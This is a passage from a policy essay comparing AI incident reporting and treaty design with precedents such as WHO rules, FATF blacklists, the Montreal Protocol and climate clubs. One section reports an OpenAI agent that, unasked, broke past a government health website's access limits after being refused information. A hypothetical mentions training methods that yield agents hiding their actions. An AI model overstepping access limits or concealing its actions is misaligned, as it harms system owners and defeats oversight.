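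*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

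States have a strong reason to report one type of AI incident. American and Chinese experts warned in September that if an AI system interfered with a country's nuclear command network, its government might have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their proposal). A government whose companies had lost control of such a system would want to explain this at once, because silence would risk far more than a trade ban. But a government that really had attacked could say the same thing, so the other side would need some way to check the claim.

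The incentive to warn other countries is much weaker when an incident stays inside one country. Suppose an American developer finds that a common training method produces agents that hide what they are doing. Chinese developers may use the same method, and a warning would help them. But there would be no crisis to defuse, and the warning would also reveal the American developer's methods and failures to a competitor.

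*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The centres exchange notices in a fixed format at any hour, mostly about steps that arms control treaties require. This works because each government controls its own weapons and knows what it has done with them. But private companies build frontier AI, and the American government relies largely on information they volunteer. Al-Sayed concludes that a similar channel would be pointless without regulation of the companies.

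The objection is strong because a report has to pass through both the company and its government. If companies told their government about 60% of serious incidents and the government passed on 60% of those, the other country would hear about only 36%. The same problem arose in Wuhan, where the national government depended on local officials who had reasons to keep quiet. The WHO can at least ask a government about a rumoured outbreak and expect an answer within a day, but no third party has that role for AI incidents between the United States and China.

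### The OpenAI agent in Australia

A case that Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed on 23 September shows how an AI incident can remain hidden. An OpenAI agent had, without being asked, got behind the public part of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. ABC News reports in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) that the agent broke in after the site denied it information. Compton (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive".

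OpenAI told Australia about the breach on 10 September, in an email to a government department's general address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, which would mean a delay of almost eight weeks. OpenAI dates it to June, and Fortune's *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026) puts the delay at nearly three months. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for some of that time, since it says it discovered the behaviour in a review of its models' activity. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach, and officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them twelve days after the email.

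The report was useful to Australia because OpenAI described the weakness that the agent had exploited, and the government closed the site and moved the data to safer systems. OpenAI received a public rebuke and faced an inquiry that would consider whether it could be criminally charged. Albanese was entitled to object to the delay, and a government can hardly ignore a break-in because the intruder admitted it. But another developer in the same position would notice that OpenAI might have avoided the rebuke and the inquiry by saying nothing.

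An epidemic rarely stays secret for long, because patients go to hospitals, cross borders and infect people whom other governments can test. An AI agent that misbehaves may leave traces only in the developer's records and the logs of the system it entered. If this happens inside the company's own network, only a few employees may know. The chance of discovery, which determined the outcome in the numerical example, may be much lower for AI than for disease.

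### Making AI incidents easier to report

Finding incidents independently would do most to persuade developers to report them. Governments and cloud companies could search their logs for signs of AI agents and compare their findings, much as the WHO gathers rumours of disease. Inspectors who monitor chips would be less useful, because a chip's activity does not show that an agent has broken into a health website. Developers' employees may know more than log searches or chip monitoring would reveal, so the confidential whistleblowing channels that governments promised in the Paris Call would also help.

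Aviation offers a good precedent for protecting those who report. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty for developers that report incidents promptly but keep them liable for the damage. Full immunity would be a mistake, because fear of liability gives developers a reason to prevent incidents.

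Experience with disease outbreaks gives less hope that limits on how other states react would work. The health regulations already set such limits, and many states ignored them in 2009 and again in 2021. They were not always wrong to do so. New Zealand closed its borders early in the COVID-19 pandemic, contrary to the WHO's general advice, and kept deaths low for two years. A government that learned of a dangerous flaw in a foreign AI model might also have good reason to block the model, even if this made states less willing to report the next flaw.

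The United States and China could more easily agree in advance on a procedure for the first hours after an alert, covering who answers, what evidence the sender must supply and which military steps both will hold off on while they check. They also need to agree on a list of reportable incidents, and the four questions in the health regulations would be a reasonable starting point. None of this would help Australia, which is not part of the channel and heard about its own breach from the company responsible.

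## Money laundering: a list that makes markets punish states

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes lists of countries that do too little to stop money laundering, in which criminals pass off their profits as legitimate income. The FATF cannot penalise these countries, just as the WHO cannot penalise a government that hides an outbreak, but banks and investors have reasons to avoid listed countries.

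### Reviews and lists

The G7 set up the FATF in 1989 with a one-year mandate to study how governments could combat the laundering of drug profits. It has no founding treaty and now has about 40 members. Its rules are 40 "recommendations", which also cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Among other things, the FATF asks states to make laundering a crime and to require banks to find out who their customers really are and report suspicious payments.

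Members review one another every several years. A team of experts from other governments and international bodies checks whether a country's laws match the recommendations, then visits to see whether the laws work. It rates the country on each recommendation and on 11 outcomes, such as whether launderers go to prison. The country can dispute the draft report before all members discuss it at the plenary. In the round of reviews that began in 2013, the lowest rating on six of the 11 outcomes was enough to start the listing process. The country then normally had a year to improve. The plenary decides by consensus, but in practice one objection does not stop a listing.

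| List | What the FATF asks of other countries | Who was on it after the October 2026 meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Restrict financial dealings with the country | Iran, North Korea |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Make banks examine customers and payments from the country more closely | Myanmar |
| Grey list | Take the listing into account when judging risk | 18 countries and territories, including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam |

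A country on the FATF's *grey list* (2026) has promised to fix its faults by agreed dates. At its October plenary, the FATF took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the list and put Vietnam on notice for slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

The FATF's founders rejected blacklists and relied on reviews and peer pressure for the first 11 years. The FATF named 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001, and it has used the present system since 2010.

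### Why countries outside the FATF comply

More than 200 jurisdictions belong to FATF's network (FATF, 2025). Most are not FATF members and had no part in writing its recommendations, but belong to one of nine regional bodies that have promised to follow them.

Their main reason is access to foreign banks. A bank in a small country usually cannot make payments in dollars by itself, so it keeps an account with a large "correspondent" bank in a financial centre. If criminal money passes through that account, the correspondent may have to answer to its own regulator. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay the US government $1.9 billion, partly because it had failed to stop the laundering of Mexican drug money. A correspondent earns little from a small country's banks, so it may prefer to drop them when the country looks risky.

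Regulators also pass the lists on to firms. After the October meeting, the US Treasury's financial crime office told American banks to consider the FATF's position on the listed countries when reviewing their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). New Zealand's regulator tells firms to keep up to date with both lists.

The political scientist Julia Morse calls this process market enforcement. According to a UCLA summary of her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the last step comes when foreign banks restrict lending to a listed country and its own banks press their government for new laws. Banks would normally resist regulation, but the restrictions give them a reason to demand it. No government has to take on the burden of punishing another, because each foreign bank restricts lending to protect itself. This avoids the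 problem that followed the IAEA's findings on Iran, when the next step depended on states with vetoes.

### What happens to money and laws after a listing

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. She also compared what banks owed one another across borders when a country was on a list and when it was not, using quarterly figures for 2010 to 2015. Listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in these debts.

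A 2021 working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found a much wider loss. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, using machine learning to choose which of the many other influences on capital flows to control for. They estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

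*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a more recent paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, uses the known dates on which the FATF announces its decisions. It found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP after a country was listed, between a sixth and a third of the IMF estimate. A test for a sudden drop at the point of listing gave a similar result, 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70% of the loss, probably because correspondent banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed.

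Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubted that markets punish listed countries. In later work they repeated Morse's analysis and found that gaps in the economic data had reduced it to ten countries and 656 quarterly observations. When they left out the variables with gaps, they could use 135 countries and 2,680 observations, and the effect shrank to 2–3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant fall in foreign direct investment, purchases of listed countries' shares and bonds, or World Bank aid.

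Case-Ruchala and Nance attribute this to how banks judge risk. A bank may have to consult dozens of conflicting lists, and it can buy detailed reports on individual customers from specialist companies. A label for a whole country adds little to this information. They argue that governments comply because they believe a listing will hurt them, and that this belief has spread without much evidence.

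Listing seems more likely to have a modest effect than none. The margin of error in the larger sample rules out a fall of 14% but not one of 5 or 6%, and the method based on announcement dates better separates the effect of listing from that of problems the country already had. But Case-Ruchala and Nance argue persuasively that fear accounts for much of the list's influence. Governments hire consultants to prepare for a review and change their laws before they are listed, so the threat can change their behaviour even if banks would have done little in response to a listing.

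### Laws that satisfy reviewers

Compliance with the FATF's rules has risen, but it is uncertain whether the rules have reduced money laundering. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites the FATF's own figures as evidence of success: 76% of countries complied with the 40 recommendations in 2022, compared with 36% in 2012. These figures mostly describe laws and institutions. The same FATF report gave about 97% of the countries it had assessed a low or moderate rating for getting banks and other businesses to prevent laundering. Trager and colleagues acknowledge in a note that trends in laundering are hard to measure.

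Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the rules for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails asking firms around the world to set up companies whose owners would stay hidden. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none. Firms in rich countries did worse than those in the tax havens that the FATF had put under most pressure. The threat of listing may therefore have changed practice in some havens, while the countries that wrote the rules followed them less carefully.

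This is a problem of incentives. A listed government wants to get off the list with as little effort as possible, and reviewers can check a statute or count prosecutions much more easily than they can verify a fall in crime. The FATF added the 11 outcomes to its reviews for this reason, but a government can also bring prosecutions just to satisfy the reviewers.

Much of the harm falls on poorer countries. Just Security reports that after a grey-listing, commercial lenders and donors such as the World Bank often treat the whole country as high-risk and slow or stop their payments. Its *Rethinking Risk* describes how the rules against terrorist financing hamper charities, including those that deliver humanitarian aid. Some governments also abuse the rules deliberately. In *Weaponisation of the FATF Standards*, Reimer (2024) set out to turn scattered reports of such abuse into systematic evidence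 that campaigners could use.

South Africa is the only African country among the FATF's full members. In October 2025 the FATF let Nigeria and Jamaica attend as guests, as Kenya already did, but guests have no part in consensus decisions. A 2024 reform probably helped more by focusing the listing process on FATF members, rich countries and countries with large financial sectors, and by giving the poorest countries more time before a listing.

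### Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Russia

The FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018 because of weaknesses in its measures against terrorist financing. The United States and its European allies had proposed the listing. According to press reports, China and Saudi Arabia first objected and then gave way, leaving only Turkey opposed. By June 2021 Pakistan had largely completed 26 of the 27 tasks in its action plan. The FATF kept it on the list because it had not done enough to prosecute the leaders of UN-designated terrorist groups, and added a second plan on money laundering. A month later India's foreign minister told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. Pakistan said his remark proved that the process was political. The FATF removed Pakistan from the list in October 2022.

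India lobbied, but the FATF's stated reason was serious. Hafiz Saeed, whose group carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks, had lived fairly openly in Pakistan for years. In 2020, when the country was on the grey list and at risk of being blacklisted, a Pakistani court convicted him of financing terrorism. Pakistan's failure to act against terrorist financing was real, though politics probably explains why the FATF's members gave the country so much attention.

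The United Arab Emirates spent 23 months on the list, less than half as long as Pakistan. The FATF removed it in February 2024 after an inspection visit, saying it had completed its plan. The Emirates had prosecuted more launderers, asked other countries for legal help more often and improved its supervision of businesses such as property agents. Anti-corruption groups thought the decision premature, since Russian money had poured into Dubai after the invasion of Ukraine. Two months later the European Parliament refused to take the Emirates off the EU's own list of high-risk countries. The EU removed the country in 2025, shortly after the two opened trade talks.

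The Emirates may well have met the FATF's formal conditions. More worryingly, those conditions may have measured official activity while the country remained an attractive place to hide money. A rich government can hire staff and open cases faster than a poor one, so it can leave the list sooner even without favouritism.

The FATF's treatment of Russia was openly political. In February 2023 it suspended Russia's membership, a step for which the Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure. It said the war in Ukraine violated its core principles, including its commitment to international cooperation and the security of the financial system. It did not claim that Russia's controls on laundering had collapsed, and its 2019 review of Russia had been fairly favourable. Ukraine wanted the FATF to go further and blacklist Russia. In October 2024 the members again declined, though they warned all countries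 about schemes to evade the sanctions on Russia, according to Ukrinform's *Russia not added to FATF 'blacklist' again; membership remains suspended*. The suspension was still in force in February 2026.

Suspending a member over a war is a political decision that governments can defend openly. Blacklisting Russia would have damaged the FATF more, because banks are supposed to read the list as a judgement about financial controls. Even Russia still treats it as one; its central bank posted the FATF's *grey list* of June 2026 on its website.

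The countries that have stayed off the lists are stronger evidence of politics than any of the three cases. The FATF has listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, but never a member of the G7. Its 2016 review gave the United States the lowest rating for identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to correct this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from reporting their owners.

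In 2019, the European Commission proposed a stricter list of its own, which included Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The EU's member states unanimously rejected it after American and Saudi protests (Zerden 2022, a review of Morse's book).

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose applying the same kind of pressure to AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. Certified countries would refuse to import any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also block exports of specialised chips to uncertified countries, as export controls already do for other reasons.

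Each country would license its own developers and data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring licences for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The computing threshold would now cover many models well behind the frontier, and Trager and colleagues expected that regulators would have to keep adjusting it. National regulators would inspect the companies, so foreign inspectors would not need access to company secrets, which they might need under an IAEA for AI. A country without a capable regulator could ask the new organisation to monitor its companies.

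In the strictest version, a country could be certified only if its laws contained the trade bans. This rule is meant to stop states from free-riding on one another's enforcement, because a state that stopped enforcing the bans would lose its certificate and its access to the other markets. The FATF's recommendations similarly require countries to act against those on the black list.

The comparison with the FATF is weaker on detection. Banks record where a payment came from, but a car designed with the help of an uncertified model looks like any other car, and anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. The bans would work best on chips and on paid access to large models, where there is a seller to hold responsible.

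The main difficulty is that the organisation most needs to certify the countries with the largest markets and most of the chips. Banks give up very little when they avoid a small country, but if Europe refused to certify the United States, it would lose the leading American models and American-designed chips. European governments were unwilling to put even Guam, a US territory, on a list of laundering risks.

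Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state leaves the strict version, others could follow one after another. Suppose a small country can sell AI products worth 100 abroad, with 40 going to the United States and 20 each to China, the EU and the rest of the world. Certification costs it 5. Certified countries trade only with one another, so uncertified countries can trade only among themselves.

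| Large markets without certification | The small country's gain if certified | Its gain if uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 0 |
| The United States | 55 | 40 |
| The United States and China | 35 | 60 |

While everyone is certified, no small country would consider leaving. If the United States left, a small country would still do better to stay, but if China left too, the small country would do better to follow them. The decision becomes a coordination problem because each departure makes the certified group less valuable to those who remain. The example understates American influence because it leaves out the small country's need for chips.

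A group of countries could start without the United States and hope that American companies would want certification enough to persuade their government to join. Trager and colleagues recommend trying a small group in parallel with global talks, and note that American technology firms adopted European privacy rules to keep their European customers. But those firms could comply individually, whereas under the proposal even a careful American developer could not sell to certified countries while the US government refused to take part. Certifying individual companies would avoid this problem. Trager and colleagues allow for some monitoring of foreign companies, though they expect it to be controversial.

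They also suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries most advanced in AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That might persuade the United States and China to join. It would also put the two governments with the most at stake on the body that decides whether their own regulators are good enough.

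## Ozone and climate treaties: paying states to join and penalising those who stay out

The trade ban that Trager and colleagues propose against uncertified countries has a precedent in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. This part of the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, could destroy the ozone layer. Limits on CFCs invite free-riding, as limits on greenhouse gases do. Yet the Montreal Protocol's members have stopped making almost all the chemicals it originally covered, while the two main treaties on limiting greenhouse gas emissions, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, have achieved much less. The ozone problem was easier to solve, but the Montreal Protocol's negotiators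 also gave states better reasons to join.

### Why states joined the Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as tightened at later meetings, required rich members to cut their use of the main CFCs to a quarter of the 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could comply ten years later.

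Members restricted trade with states that stayed out. From 1990 they had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and a year later they listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, that most members would also stop importing from non-members. At first, only developing members were barred from exporting CFCs to non-members, under the original text reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*. In 1990 the members extended this ban to all members. A non-member could keep trading if it proved it was meeting the limits, so the bans penalised states for using the chemicals rather than for failing to sign. South Korea joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports of cars and refrigerators.

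Poorer members also received money, through the Multilateral Fund that governments agreed to set up in 1990. It pays developing countries' extra costs of complying (their "agreed incremental costs"), such as converting a refrigerator factory to another gas. Rich members contribute according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget. The treaty states that developing countries' compliance will depend on this help, and a country that cannot comply because the help is lacking can ask the other members to reconsider its case. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for such a fund.

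The negotiators also protected the first states to join. The treaty would not take effect until at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A country could therefore ratify early without the risk of giving up CFCs while its main competitors carried on. The parties met both conditions in time for the treaty to take effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest possible date.

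CFC producers had less reason to resist controls than the oil and coal industries have today. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. They were also best placed to develop substitutes, which they could sell at higher prices once the treaty removed the cheaper product. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed controls for years, but began to support an international limit in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

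The United States would have gained even by acting alone. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's limits would cost the country about $21 billion and yield more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If no other country had cut its CFCs, the benefits would still have exceeded $1.3 trillion. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, therefore hardly faced a prisoners' dilemma. The trade bans and the fund were needed mainly to bring in countries that valued the ozone layer less or could not afford the change.

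### Membership, money and chemicals

The treaty has 198 parties, including every UN member, and none has ever left. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali and added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the list of controlled substances. HFCs warm the climate, and the treaty had once encouraged their use as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 parties had ratified this amendment by November 2026. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment does not begin until 2033, so most governments have ratified well before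 any penalty applies.

All this has cost donors fairly little. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports grants of $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries. The fund's budget started at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, then stayed at roughly $500 million for each three-year period until 2024, when it rose to $965 million.

The money is now less certain. Refindustry reports that some delegations at the meeting that set the $965 million budget questioned whether contributions were binding. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to a 2026 document of the Ozone Secretariat. In November the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money. Since the treaty makes poorer members' compliance depend on this help, a shortage of funds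 could give some of them an excuse to miss their HFC targets.

If the parties fail to reach consensus, they can tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote, provided that majorities of both rich and developing members agree. The new limits then bind everyone. So far the parties have always reached consensus. According to IISD, a quarrel over which Eastern European country should sit on the committee that reviews non-compliance held up the November 2025 meeting. Officials warned the following year that the quarrel might force the first vote in the treaty's history.

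### How scientists caught the secret production of CFC-11

Members report their own production and trade to the secretariat, so a government can report zero while factories in its territory keep making CFCs. But scientists can check the reported total, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and anyone can sample the air.

Production of CFC-11, a gas once commonly used to make insulating foam, should have almost ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that its concentration in the air had been falling much more slowly since 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that somebody was probably making it again. Their measurements suggested that the source was in eastern Asia but did not identify a country. The Environmental Investigation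 Agency, a campaign group, then questioned Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues located the source more precisely, using computer models of the wind and measurements from two islands downwind of China, one South Korean and one Japanese. At least 40 to 60% of the global increase came from eastern China, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

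China inspected its foam industry, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people responsible. Officials reported finding illegal stocks that were far too small to explain the measurements, but emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level by 2019. No other member imposed a penalty. Exposure seems to have been enough, probably because the Chinese government gained little from the illegal trade and had accepted about $150 million from the fund to close its CFC plants.

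Luck also played a part, since few monitoring stations are close enough to industrial regions to identify a source. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) announces pilot projects to improve monitoring, but in November 2026 the parties could not agree on the terms for countries that would host new stations. The parties also have yet to explain why the air contains more HFC-23 than members' reports account for. HFC-23 is a by-product of making refrigerants and warms the climate 14,800 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The parties asked for more research and encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily.

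### The ten states with a penalty for outsiders

In the earlier example of ten states, a state gave up 3.5 by restraining itself, and its restraint gave every state 1. The agreement could keep only four members because a state gained 2.5 by leaving a larger group. A penalty of at least 2.5 on every outsider removes that gain. A state that leaves the full group of ten then gets at most 9 − 2.5 = 6.5, the same as it got as a member, so full membership is stable.

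At the start, however, there are no members to impose a penalty. Suppose each member can impose a loss of 0.6 on each outsider by refusing to trade with it. The total penalty on each outsider then grows with the number of members.

| Members so far | Penalty on each outsider | An outsider gets by staying out | It gets by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
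| 9 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

A group of four does not grow, because a fifth state would lose 0.1 by joining. But if a fifth state joins anyway, each remaining state gains by following, and all ten become members. Both four and ten are now stable sizes. The incentive problem has become a coordination problem with a threshold, because a state's best choice depends on whether it expects enough others to join.

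A treaty helps states cross the threshold if it enters into force only after enough of them have ratified it. If no state has to restrain itself until six have ratified, the first five risk nothing by ratifying, and the sixth raises its own payoff from 0 to 2.5. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule worked this way, except that it counted consumption as well as countries.

The example assumes that members lose nothing by refusing to trade. If refusing cost each member 0.7 for every outsider, six members facing four outsiders would each lose 2.8, more than the 2.5 they gain from the agreement, and nobody would believe their threat. Nine members facing one outsider would each lose only 0.7, so their threat would be believable. A penalty that also hurts members is therefore much better at bringing in the last few states than at starting the group. The CFC trade bans cost members fairly little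 because they could buy the chemicals from one another and would soon stop using them anyway.

Members can also pay states to join instead of penalising those that stay out. With nine members and no penalty, the tenth state needs 2.5 to make joining worthwhile. Its restraint is worth 1 to each of the nine, so each could pay it 0.28 and still gain. But if any state could claim this payment, members would have a reason to leave and ask for it. The Montreal Protocol limits this incentive by defining which countries may receive money, so a rich country cannot qualify by threatening to leave.

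### Kyoto and Paris

Neither of the two climate treaties penalises outsiders.

| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to cut | All members, developing countries later | Industrialised countries only | Each member sets its own target |
| Cost of staying out | Loss of trade in the chemicals and products containing them | None | None |
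| Help for poorer members | A fund that pays the agreed extra costs | Sale of credits from projects that cut emissions | Climate finance, with no fixed share for each donor |
| Who left | Nobody | Canada | The United States, twice |

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that exempted them, and in 2001 President George W. Bush refused to ratify the protocol.

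Kyoto also had a threshold for entry into force, but without a penalty for staying out, it could not draw in the remaining countries. The threshold did give Russia a strong bargaining position, because after the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could take effect only if Russia joined. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

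Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, which a country could avoid by not accepting a target for that period. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, gave notice of withdrawal in 2011. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in but took no targets after 2012. The economist William Nordhaus said Kyoto collapsed because "there were no penalties for dropping out", according to IIASA's *William Nordhaus* (2014). The members that kept their targets met them for the first period, but much of the reduction came from the decline of heavy industry in eastern Europe after 1990, before the treaty existed.

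The Kyoto Protocol let companies in developing countries earn credits by destroying the gas HFC-23. The credits were worth so much more than the cost of destroying the gas that some factories in China and India had a reason to make more of it in order to destroy it. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013. The ozone fund avoids this problem when it pays only the extra cost of a change.

The Paris Agreement brought in nearly every state by letting each choose its own target. Members must submit a new target every five years and report on their progress, but they face no penalty for missing their targets. By November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new plans and 140 had filed their first progress reports, according to a draft text in the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and faced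 no trade penalty under the treaty either time.

The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, defends the treaty's results in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026). He states that the world is heading for about 2.6°C of warming if countries carry out all their current pledges, compared with well over 4°C without UN cooperation. That is a real improvement, but it is still well above the treaty's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and countries may not keep their pledges. It is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to the treaty. Stiell adds that more than 90% of new renewable power projects generate electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels would. Cheaper substitutes make cutting emissions less expensive whether or not a country has signed a treaty, although the treaty may have encouraged the investment that lowered their price.

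Payments are also becoming less reliable. Gabbatiss (2026) found in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that public pledges of money to help developing countries deal with climate change fell by more than 70% in 2026. At COP31, held in Antalya in November, governments failed to agree on the main joint decision but settled several narrower questions.

### Nordhaus's climate club

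In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed adding the penalty that climate treaties lack for countries that stay out. Members of a club would each put a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, through a tax or a market in permits, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods, since its purpose is to persuade countries to join.

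He tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if it gains economically. He tried four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. When he started the model with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, the group collapsed every time.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | What the tariff achieves |
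|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All regions join at about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All regions join at about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | A tariff of 5% secures over 90% of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

The club works least well when it requires the deepest emissions cuts. A higher carbon price makes joining much more expensive but doesn't change what the tariff costs an outsider. At medium tariffs, a target carbon price of $100 even produces a lower average price than a target of $50, because so many countries choose to pay the tariff rather than join.

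Nordhaus gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club that already includes the other rich countries, with a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, joining would cost it a net $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside than outside. Most of that comes from the $36.7 billion it would gain by charging tariffs on the countries still outside, and this income would disappear if they all joined. The United States would then stay only to avoid the loss from being the one country outside, which Nordhaus puts at $10 billion a year for a 2% tariff. That is only slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save by leaving.

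These figures generously assume that members profit from the tariffs they impose and that outsiders do not retaliate. In theory, a large country can gain from a small tariff, because foreign sellers may lower their prices to keep its customers. But when the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, China retaliated, and economists who studied the prices found that American importers had paid almost the whole tariff. If the penalty costs members money, the club is in the same position as the six states that could not afford to punish the other four.

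World trade rules would also forbid the tariff. Nordhaus wants governments to amend the rules to allow it and prohibit retaliation, but the amendment would need the consent of many of the countries the tariff is meant to pressure. He warns that the plan could damage an open trading system that took decades to build. He also acknowledges that treating all countries alike raises a question of justice, and suggests exempting the poorest. South Africa and a group of former Soviet states were the only regions that lost under several versions of the club, because their economies use a lot of carbon.

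Nordhaus leaves out payments between members, unlike the negotiators of the ozone treaty, because he argues that members could renegotiate any division of the gains. If three regions split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and another majority can then overturn that division. The ozone fund has avoided this for more than thirty years by paying for specific costs under fixed eligibility rules, so the problem seems manageable when the sums are small.

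The closest thing to such a club in practice is the EU's carbon border charge, which took full effect in 2026. It applies to a few imports, such as steel and cement, and depends on the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus expected such charges to bring in few countries, because most of a country's emissions come from things it does not export. Turkey and some other exporters have still begun to introduce carbon prices, partly so that they, rather than the EU, collect the money. This is weak evidence for a club, but it shows that access to a large market can influence other countries' climate policies.

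### Rewards and penalties for an AI treaty

An AI treaty could reward states for joining by giving them access to advanced chips, frontier models or members' markets, and penalise those outside by denying them that access. Ho and colleagues point out that a few countries control both cloud computing and the chip supply, so a small number of governments could withhold them. They also suggest that their proposed Frontier AI Collaborative could offer its technology to states that agree to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use.

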